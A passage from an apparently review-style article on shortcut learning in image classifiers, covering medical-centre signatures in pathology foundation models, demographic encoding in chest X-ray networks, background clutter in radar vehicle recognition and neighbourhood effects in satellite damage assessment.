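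1. Run the model on a set of small image patches and record each patch's features, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers.
2. For each patch, find the *k* others with the most similar features. These are its nearest neighbours.
3. Count how many neighbours share the patch's biological class, such as its cancer type, and how many share its centre.

There are two versions of the index, which combine the counts differently. The original divides one total by the other:

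original index = neighbours with the same biology / neighbours with the same centre

It has no upper limit, and a value above 1 means that biology dominates. PathoROB, a later benchmark, ignores neighbours that share both properties or neither, because they do not show which of the two made the features similar:

PathoROB index = same biology, other centre / (same biology, other centre + other biology, same centre)

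This version runs from 0 to 1, and biology dominates above 0.5.

Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours. Of these, 25 share its cancer type and its centre, 5 share only the cancer type, 15 share only the centre, and 5 share neither. The original index is 30/40 = 0.75, while the PathoROB index is 5/20 = 0.25. Because the two versions give different values for the same neighbours, comparing values across them is meaningless.

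*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced the original version and applied it to ten models, using 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five centres, with *k* = 50. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of Phikon, which it was meant to improve on. A simple classifier given Phikon-v2's features identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0%.

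De Jong and colleagues also traced the models' mistakes. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and, when the result was wrong, checked which centres the neighbours that voted for it came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, which had slides from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. The errors were therefore systematic, with a breast cancer patch misclassified as colon cancer because it resembled colon slides from the same laboratory.

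### PathoROB and the limits of correction

Jonah Kömen and colleagues published PathoROB in June 2026 and have made its data and code freely available, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) describes PathoROB as covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its slides come from TCGA, from a collection of oesophageal cancers and from Camelyon, the lymph-node collection that Delzer and Bender used for their two-hospital experiment.

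*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) summarises an earlier version of the results, in which the 20 models had robustness indices between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692), which partly supports the argument for broad pretraining, but none was fully robust. Combining stain normalisation with batch correction did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

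*Batch correction* adjusts the features instead of the image. The simplest form subtracts each hospital's average features from those of all its slides. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tested this on stomach slides. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the correct hospital for 91.0% of slides before correction and 70.9% afterwards, compared with 52% for always guessing the largest hospital. A stronger correction reduced hospital-identification accuracy to 57–59% but did not improve disease classification, so the hospital traces left by the simpler correction seem to have been harmless for that task.

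Subtracting each hospital's average can also remove biological signal. Suppose a feature equals 1 in tumours and 0 in normal tissue, and that tumours make up 80% of one hospital's slides and 20% of another's. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2. After subtraction, a tumour at the first hospital scores 0.2 and normal tissue at the second scores −0.2, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* notes that technical and biological differences are hard to tell apart and that complete removal is rarely feasible.

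This may be one reason for the poor results of ComBat, a widely used method that corrects the average and spread of each centre's features. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested it in 48 combinations of model, dataset and method for turning patches into a slide-level answer. A score reflecting both accuracy and robustness fell in 34 combinations and rose in 14. The average change was small (−0.63 percentage points) and depended strongly on the dataset.

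Stain normalisation has a similar weakness. *SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional methods shift even the features of models robust to staining, which suggests that these methods change more than colour.

### Fine-tuning the models themselves

In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues proposed changing the model instead of correcting its inputs or outputs. They fine-tuned ten foundation models, and the PathoROB index rose for every one, with the mean increasing from 0.72 to 0.87.

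The most striking result was for Phikon-v2, tested on Camelyon patches from five Dutch centres that had not contributed to the fine-tuning. A program sorted the patches into clusters by their features, and the clusters were compared with the known labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before fine-tuning, agreement was 0.46 with the centre and 0.00 with whether the patch contained tumour. Afterwards, it was 0.01 with the centre and 0.67 with tumour. Patches from the three centres that used the same scanner had originally grouped together, so much of the centre signature probably came from the scanner.

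The method worked less well for the older Phikon. Its index on the Camelyon patches rose only from 0.011 to 0.244, which means that the centre still dominated.

Performance on other benchmarks mostly improved, although removing the signature could also have removed useful information. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% gain in overall performance, but that figure matches the average reduction in the models' combined leaderboard ranks. The underlying scores changed much less. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

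The researchers work for Waiv (2026), a pathology software company. It has released two of the fine-tuned models, Phaet and Mascaret, and asks commercial users to contact it about licences, so it has an interest in the result. Nobody else can repeat the procedure because the company has not published the training recipe.

### A published recipe

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* appeared in November 2026 and describes a similar method, SPECTRA, in full. The paper comes from Sophont, another company, which makes one of the seven models tested. SPECTRA uses a public dataset, PLISM, whose makers cut neighbouring sections from a block containing 46 types of human tissue. They stained the sections in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners. The 91 images are aligned, so each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them.

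Each training step uses two images of the same tissue, made with different combinations of stain and scanner, and takes patches from the same 900 locations in both. For every patch in one image, the network has to find the matching patch among the 900 in the other. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the network can't use the laboratory's signature to find the match and has to rely on the tissue.

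The network's error is again −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability it gives to the matching patch. Leaving out a refinement for similar tissues,

*p* = exp(*s* / 0.07) / [sum of exp(*s′* / 0.07) over all 900 candidates]

Here *s* is the similarity between the features of the two matching patches, and *s′* is the similarity for each candidate. If the match has a similarity of 0.6 and every other candidate has 0.5, *p* is only 0.5%. If the others fall to 0, *p* rises to 85%. Training therefore makes features more similar for images of the same tissue from different scanners, and less similar for images of different tissue.

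The original parameters stay frozen. SPECTRA trains a small set of added parameters, less than 5% of the model's size, and the best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 steps. Five models took part in both fine-tuning studies:

| Model | PathoROB index, original | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
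| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The close agreement makes Waiv's result more believable, since anyone can rerun SPECTRA. Its index is slightly inflated, though, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training.

However, SPECTRA lowered scores in 20 of 21 comparisons on one set of TCGA classification tasks, by an average of 5 percentage points. The researchers say the models may have lost useful biological information, or may have stopped using shortcuts that raise scores on the TCGA test. Howard and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible. Repeating the test with all data from each site kept in the same fold would help to decide between the two.

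### CRoMa and the images that an average hides

Grisi and colleagues criticise the PathoROB index for counting neighbours without considering how close they are and for pooling all the counts into one number. The index also leaves out any patch whose nearest neighbours each share both its biology and its centre, or neither. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the index, depending on the model, so two models' scores could be based on quite different sets of patches.

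Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every patch a score. For each patch, it takes the average distance *B* to the five nearest patches with the same biology from another centre, and the average distance *C* to the five nearest with different biology from the same centre:

CRoMa = (*C* − *B*) / (*C* + *B*)

If *B* is 0.2 and *C* is 0.3, the margin is +0.2, and biology dominates. If the distances are swapped, the margin is −0.2, and the centre dominates.

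Of the 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues tested on Camelyon, 13 had a positive median margin. But every model had some patches for which the centre dominated, from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median margin of 0.20, but 13% of patches lacked a positive margin for Virchow2 and 23% for CONCH. The tests covered only the original models, so they do not show whether fine-tuning improves the worst patches or mainly those that were already fairly good.

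The margin also predicts reliance on shortcuts. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's features while making the centre match the label more and more closely. Models with a higher median margin lost less accuracy. The rank correlation across three datasets was between 0.88 and 0.93 on test images from the training centres, and between 0.64 and 0.85 on images from unseen centres. The PathoROB index did about as well on the training centres (0.86 to 0.92). CRoMa therefore adds little for ranking models, and its main advantage is showing which images are at risk.

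### From a better index to better diagnoses

Both measures describe a model's features, but a classifier built on those features may not use the remaining centre information. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well performance on a specific task, such as predicting survival, transfers to a new laboratory.

A model can also have weak signatures and still perform poorly on the medical task. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate cancer grading, where the difference between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored. Their nine slides came from nine patients at one hospital, so they measured the signatures of individual slides, not of laboratories. Virchow2, the model with the best original Robustness Index, had one of the weakest slide signatures but graded only 47.2% of patches correctly on slides it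 had not trained on. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature and the highest accuracy, 59.7%. Nine slides are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that a weak signature does not guarantee accurate grading.

Even with an accurate model, a patient's diagnosis can depend on the scanner. The SPECTRA paper cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on several devices. The AUC stayed largely stable, but the predicted probabilities shifted, which could move a patient across the threshold for a diagnosis. SPECTRA may not fix this, because the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes got worse for four of its seven models. Neither fine-tuning study compared patients' diagnoses before and after fine-tuning at a hospital new to the model, which would be the most direct test of whether a higher index benefits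 patients.

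## Patient age, sex and race: information encoded and information used

Pathology features can reveal which laboratory made a slide even if a classifier built on them ignores that information. Networks can likewise estimate age, sex and race from medical images, but this does not show that a classifier uses that information. Many classifiers make more errors for some groups of patients than for others, and the presence of this information in the images is not enough to establish why.

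A network *encodes* an attribute, such as sex, if another program can work out the attribute from the network's features. It *uses* the attribute if changing the information about it, while keeping the signs of disease the same, would change the network's output.

Researchers usually measure whether a network encodes age, sex or race with a *linear probe*. They freeze the trained network, remove its output layer and train a new one to predict the attribute from the same features. The new layer can only compute a weighted sum, so a high AUC means the information was easy to read from the features.

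As an invented example, suppose that a chest X-ray network produces two features, *a* for the amount of fluid around the lungs and *b* for the outline of breast tissue. Its output layer computes

disease score = 2*a* + 0*b*

A probe that puts all its weight on *b* could predict sex almost perfectly, yet changing *b* has no effect on the disease score. If training had produced the score 2*a* + 0.5*b* instead, women would get higher scores than men with the same amount of fluid. The probe would be equally accurate with either score, because it learns its own weights.

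### From "encodes race" to "diagnoses by race"

The claim that a model encodes race and therefore diagnoses by race has three premises:

1. A network can recognise a patient's race from a medical image.
2. A network trained to detect disease encodes race in its features.
3. A network uses what it encodes.
4. So the network's diagnoses depend on the patient's race.

A classifier can encode a patient's age, sex or race without using it to make predictions, so each classifier needs its own evidence of use. Attributing a gap in accuracy between groups to the use of race as a shortcut requires still more evidence, because such gaps can also come from wrong labels, too few training images or a disease that looks different in different groups. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) write cautiously in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* that a model "may" take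 such shortcuts.

The best-known evidence for premise 1 comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 in internal tests and 0.96 to 0.98 in external ones. The AUC for mammograms was 0.81.

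| Possible source of the information | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Predict race from the disease labels alone | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from these alone | 0.65 at most |
| Visible disease | Use only X-rays with no finding | 0.94 |
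| Dense bone | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |

Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine could also recognise race. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough, and some networks succeeded on images so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues did not find the source, and they accept that several weak differences could combine. Disease may be one of them, since the AUC was only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases.

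Race may be harder to recognise in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks using heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well at new institutions, but did not predict race well. The paper attributes their limited success with race to known confounders.

Gichoya and colleagues also write that models "appear to make use of this capability", meaning their ability to recognize a patient's race, to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. This is an assumption, because their experiments tested only recognition. The evidence of unequal outcomes came from earlier studies that had not tested whether race was the cause.

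### Testing for use

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined this step in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, after an early version of the race study appeared. They applied the same kind of probe to four networks, using chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection.

| Network that supplied the features | AUC for White | AUC for Asian | AUC for Black |
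|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random parameters, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features from a network never trained on X-rays were as informative about race as features from a disease classifier. A probe that successfully predicts race from a network's features is therefore poor evidence that the network learned to detect race during disease training. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity. If the probe fails to predict an attribute, the network is probably not using it, but if the probe succeeds, the network may or may not be using it.

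They then looked for signs that the classifiers used the encoded information. With the same threshold for all patients, the classifiers more often labelled ill patients healthy if they were Black, by 3 percentage points in CheXpert and 5 in MIMIC-CXR. But Black patients in these collections were younger on average and had different rates of disease. When the researchers resampled the test images to equalise age and disease rates, the gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank in MIMIC-CXR. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

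They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its accuracy on disease hardly changed, and its features varied along a different direction for disease than for sex and race. This is the real-world counterpart of a disease score that gives *b* no weight. They found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race, but warn that their method, which relied partly on inspecting plots, could miss weak links.

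### The shortcut test

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, test for use by changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute. For age, the test works as follows:

1. Give the disease network a second output layer that predicts age.
2. During training, adjust the shared features according to the disease error plus λ times the age error. A positive λ makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative λ makes them encode it less.
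3. Train many networks with different values of λ. The researchers used 25 values and five random starts for each, giving 125 networks.
4. For each network, measure how accurately a new probe predicts age and how much the disease classifier's error rates vary with age.
5. Check whether the two measurements rise and fall together.

If the error gap between age groups changes with how strongly the network encodes age, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, it has another cause.

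The researchers applied the test to pleural effusion in the NIH chest X-rays. They also removed selected training images to make one dataset with a stronger link between age and effusion and another with almost none. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks that encoded age more strongly tended to have larger gaps.

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation of encoding with error gap | Average AUC for effusion |
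|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Close to 0 | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.883 |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 | 0.901 |

Networks that encoded age equally well could differ greatly in how much a patient's age affected their output. Among networks from which probes predicted age with an average error of about nine years, the odds of an alarm changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data. The effect depended on whether age predicted the label in the training images. The biased data also gave the highest AUC, so a developer who compared datasets by AUC alone would have chosen the worst one.

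The test did find a shortcut for race. Among networks that detected an enlarged heart in CheXpert images, stronger encoding of race correlated with larger gaps between Black and White patients (r = 0.47). Some of the networks had smaller gaps than the original with no loss of accuracy. Premise 3 requires this kind of evidence, although this result applies only to that task and dataset.

In one skin classifier's data, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The network encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Here, by contrast, changing how the network encoded age had no significant effect on the gap in sensitivity, so removing the age information would probably not have helped older patients.

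The test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size. It also needs reliable error rates for every group and a wide range of encoding strengths, which varying λ does not always produce.

### Corrections that fail at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. In several combinations of task and attribute, networks that encoded the attribute more strongly also had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to declare a patient healthy, and 0.71 for race when it was to detect effusion. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Brown and colleagues that equal encoding can go with very different gaps. Brown and colleagues compared networks trained on different datasets, whereas Yang and Zhang's networks shared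 one dataset and so the same link between attribute and disease.

After ordinary training, the rate at which the network missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Several correction methods, including adversarially removing the demographic attribute from the features, closed such gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC, but some of the fairer networks gave less accurate probabilities.

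The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but a small gap in Boston was a less reliable sign of a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. In the five combinations where it was negative, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals.

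A gap in error rates between groups can also first appear when a model moves to a new hospital. One network trained at Stanford wrongly declared ill men and ill women healthy about equally often there. In Boston, this error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 higher for women. Equalising the error rates at Stanford could not have prevented this gap, because the move affected men and women differently.

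Yang and colleagues tested how to choose a network when only the original hospital's data are available. On average over 42 external comparisons, the network that encoded the attribute least was closer in fairness to the fairest available network than the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Encoding can therefore be a useful warning sign when comparing networks trained on the same data, even though it does not prove that a network uses the attribute.

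### Why age is the hard case

Age changes the risk of many diseases, so using it can make a classifier more accurate, just as using a hospital's disease rate can. But if a disease is rarer in young people, a classifier that uses age will give them lower scores for the same signs, and with a single threshold for all ages it will tend to miss a larger share of their cases.

Age can also be hard to separate from disease in an image. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so deleting features associated with age might also delete signs of glaucoma. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposes a way to tell this overlap from a shortcut. The method removes age and sex from a model's features, retrains a simple classifier and records the loss in AUC, then repeats this on pairs of ill and healthy patients of similar age and the same sex. Age no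 longer predicts disease among these pairs, so the loss should disappear if it was due to a shortcut and remain if it was due to overlap.

Removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by up to 0.09 on PAPILA, a small glaucoma dataset. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test can reliably detect. Sharma concludes that all 12 were shortcuts. However, PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. The test can also understate an overlap. When Sharma added an artificial one, the AUC loss was 0.125 before matching, but the test measured only 0.007.

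"Shortcut" is also a broad term here, because the benefit of knowing age would vanish after matching patients and controls by age, even where age affects the risk of a disease. PAPILA is a clearer case. Its healthy volunteers were younger than its patients, so the dataset's link between age and glaucoma partly reflects who was recruited. Further training on PAPILA nearly doubled the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes, from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, while the AUC barely changed.

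### Foundation models and vision-language models

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the features of six models encode 24 patient attributes and how much linear classifiers use them. The researchers removed one attribute at a time from the features, retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, and recorded the average loss in AUC.

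| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Loss in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict but among the least used. How strongly an attribute was linked to a finding in the hospital's data explained about half of the variation in these losses, while the choice of model explained almost none. The removal was only linear, and a more flexible probe could still predict sex afterwards with an AUC of 0.97.

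Removing age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation together lowered AUC by 0.026 and did not narrow the gaps between age groups or between the sexes. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, got a more encouraging result when they removed age, sex and race. With features from BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model, the rate at which ill patients were classified as healthy was originally 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Removal narrowed this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUC by about 0.02. But for patients over 80, this rate went from below that of the largest group to above it. The change in the gap between Black and White patients was inconclusive.

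The two studies may disagree because they measured different gaps. Kim and colleagues compared the AUC within each group, while Askari and Golnari compared errors at a shared threshold. Raising every young patient's score by the same amount changes the errors at that threshold but not the AUC within the group.

BiomedCLIP is a *vision-language model*, which learns from images paired with text and can answer written questions about an image. CheXzero is another, trained on chest X-rays and their reports without disease labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. It was about as accurate as they were overall, but its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups. On a larger collection, it wrongly classified women, younger adults and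 Black patients as healthy more often than others. Probes could predict sex, age and race from its features, while radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. The paper suggests that this encoding could explain the missed diagnoses but does not establish it. Kim and colleagues also found large differences in CheXzero's accuracy between racial groups, but removing information about race reduced its accuracy only slightly.

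Probes can also show where in a network information about disease becomes available. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues attached 17 probes to the image encoder of MedCLIP, another vision-language model, with one after each of its 16 blocks of layers and one at the end. The probes predicted disease, not age, sex or race, and the researchers studied chest drains and scanners as cues.

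For pneumothorax, the probes' confidence stayed low until the 13th block and then rose sharply for patients with the disease. The researchers link this to drains, because earlier experiments with artificial cues had found that small, local objects emerge late in a network. But confidence also rose for patients who had the disease but no drain, so the late blocks may be where the disease itself becomes recognisable. The final AUC was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without. Some of the drain labels were wrong, including three of the five the researchers checked by eye.

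The AUC for pneumothorax was about the same for men and women, although this alone does not show that the classifier ignores sex.

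## Backgrounds and neighbourhoods in radar and satellite images

An image taken from above shows mostly surroundings, whereas an X-ray shows mostly the patient. In ATRNet-STAR, a dataset of radar images of vehicles, the box around the vehicle typically covers about 12% of the image. The rest shows soil, trees or buildings, which can predict the label if different classes of object tend to appear in different surroundings. As with sex and race, finding this information in the background does not prove that a classifier uses it.

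### Why vehicles and grass go together in MSTAR

In radar vehicle recognition, a network identifies the type of a single vehicle in a small cut-out of a radar image. The vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where its metal surfaces and corners reflect the radar pulse. It also blocks the pulse, leaving a dark shadow on the ground behind it. Engineers call the echo from the surrounding ground *clutter*.

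The standard dataset is MSTAR, which American military research agencies released in the 1990s. It covers ten types of military vehicle. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the usual test, developers train a network on images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal, then test it on images taken at 15°. Networks have scored about 99% for several years.

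Such a small change of angle leaves the ground looking much the same. The collection covered three grasslands, but most of the public images come from one location, as Liu and colleagues point out. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the height, density and water content of grass all affect the radar echo. If one type of vehicle stood on taller, wetter grass than the others, its images would have distinctive clutter in both the training and the test set.

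Li and colleagues measured this link with the signal-to-clutter ratio:

ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(average brightness of vehicle / average brightness of clutter)

The ratio varied between vehicle types in a similar way in the training and test images. When the researchers rescaled the clutter to give every image a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, the networks relied less on clutter. Networks with many parameters still used clutter, probably through its texture, which rescaling leaves intact.

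To measure this reliance, the researchers hid the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter in every combination and averaged how much each region added to the score for the correct vehicle type. Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total across eight networks. In the largest network, clutter contributed 50% and the vehicle 27%.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues blacked out parts of a trained network's test images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the background clutter. These drops may overstate the network's reliance on each part, because it had never trained on images with black areas. The researchers also suggest that the background may contain real information about the vehicle's shape, because some echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground and appear outside the vehicle's outline.

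### Removing the vehicle from the image

Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting background clutter shared by the training and test images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts this history and tests whether newer data and newer networks have solved the problem. The newer data come from ATRNet-STAR, for which a drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle from four downward angles in five kinds of scene: city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil.

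Shaya trained separate networks on different versions of the images and tested each on the version it had trained on, so that any black areas in the test images had also appeared in training. A *background-only* image has a black square over the vehicle. A *target-only* image shows only the area inside that square and is black everywhere else. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a dataset, so its size gave no information about the vehicle's size.

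The square's position could still reveal the vehicle's class, because vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always in the centre. If buses tended to be further left, for example, a network could predict "bus" from the position alone. As a control, Shaya trained a network only on a map of which pixels the square covered, without the radar image.

The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs. The last two columns are for networks trained only on sandstone and bare soil.

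| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | – | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With the vehicle removed, the networks were still right far more often than chance on both standard tests, and the position of the square explains very little of this. Accuracy on MSTAR was 74.9% with a square 64 pixels wide and 73.3% with one 96 pixels wide, which leaves only a 16-pixel frame at the edge of the image. Echoes that bounced off the vehicle are therefore also an unlikely explanation, since most would lie closer to it than that frame. The cause of the link in MSTAR is still partly a guess because the relevant collection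 details are not public, as Shaya notes.

The background also predicts the vehicle well in ATRNet-STAR, which is more surprising because the dataset's designers used several scenes to avoid this problem. The standard test's random split between training and test images probably contributes. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, so a background-only network may recognise a spot where the same vehicle appeared in training. Similarly, in satellite mapping, test samples close to training samples can inflate scores.

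A background-only test, like a linear probe, can show that information is available but not that a classifier uses it. Changing the background behind a vehicle gives better evidence. Geng and colleagues, whom Shaya cites, found that accuracy on MSTAR fell to 50–60% when they swapped the background clutter in the test images.

The target-only test is also imperfect, because about two-thirds of the square in a typical ATRNet-STAR image is still ground. On MSTAR, however, Heiligers and Huizing had already cut vehicles out along their outlines and obtained 97.2%, so the vehicle alone is enough for a high score there. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy on MSTAR fell as the researchers included more of the background. But Shaya's network did slightly better with the background than without it,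 so the effect may depend on the network.

### New scenes and a radar foundation model

The accuracy of the network trained on sandstone and bare soil fell from 96.8% to 22.8% when it had to recognise vehicles in cities, factories and woodland. A network trained without the background did 8 points better on these new scenes, with gains in all three. The background had therefore helped slightly in familiar scenes but reduced accuracy in new ones, as one would expect of a shortcut.

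However, the background explains only a small part of the failure. Target-only accuracy also fell, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Liu and colleagues note that in the cluttered scenes, buildings and trees can cast a radar shadow over a vehicle, and echoes from tall objects can overlap the vehicle's own. Removing the background does not recover the echoes lost to shadow.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SARATR-X*, pretrained a foundation model on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images by training it to fill in hidden parts of them. When Shaya fine-tuned the model, it was about as accurate as ConvNeXt on full images in the standard tests, but better at identifying vehicles from the background alone. On background alone it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, compared with 73.3% and 63.3% for ConvNeXt. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in hidden parts of images may have taught the model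 to represent the texture of the ground, though nobody has tested this.

Shaya concludes that the foundation model relies on the background more. The result is more direct evidence that the model can extract more information from the background. On new scenes, including the background lowered its accuracy by 9 points (from 26.1% to 16.8%), about the same as the 8-point drop for ConvNeXt. The foundation model was also less accurate than ConvNeXt on new scenes, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, so the ranking seems to depend on how the researchers trained the networks. Pretraining on radar images did not solve the scene problem in either study.

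The angle of the radar can also become a cue. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on 30 types of vehicle at both 15° and 60°, and on the other ten types at 15° only. At 60°, the networks correctly identified only 9.0% of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. They assigned 89.5% of these images to one of the 30 types, whereas random guessing would have assigned 75%. They had apparently learned to associate the look of a 60° image with the 30 types they were trained on at that angle. A user would get a confident wrong answer instead of a warning that the vehicle was unfamiliar.

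### Damaged buildings in intact streets

The grass around a tank is unrelated to the type of tank, but the surroundings of a damaged building are more informative about its damage. Neighbouring buildings usually experience the same wind, fire or shaking and often have similar construction, so the local strength of the disaster is a confounder.

Aid agencies use satellite images to find damaged buildings, and many of the programs that help them were trained on the xBD dataset. To build xBD, Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) paired images from before and after disasters and gave each of 850,736 buildings one of four labels: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed.

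Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, tested nine models on xBD. Their main measure was macro-F1. For each damage level, F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. The models scored between 0.786 and 0.822, so they look almost equally good. The researchers then grouped the test buildings by how well they agreed with other buildings within 64 pixels, or about 30 metres.

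| Group | Definition | Buildings | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | At least 75% of neighbours have the same damage level | 43,056 | 94–96% given the correct level |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 | 50–68% recognised as damaged |
| Isolated intact | Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 | 57–78% recognised as intact |
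| Level-discordant | Damaged, with at least 25% of neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same level | 694 | 38–47% given the correct level |

The other 8,852 buildings had mixed neighbours or none. Every model missed between a third and half of the isolated damaged buildings. Such buildings are so rare that missing all of them would lower accuracy on the whole test set by only 1.3 percentage points. The problem was not visible in macro-F1 either, since the model with the highest score, which had won a competition based on xBD, ranked fifth on isolated buildings.

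Models that detected more isolated damaged buildings also tended to mislabel more isolated intact buildings as damaged. Guo and colleagues therefore averaged each model's accuracy on the two groups. Calling every building damaged would score 50% on this measure, and the nine models scored only 61% to 67%.

### Moving a building without changing it

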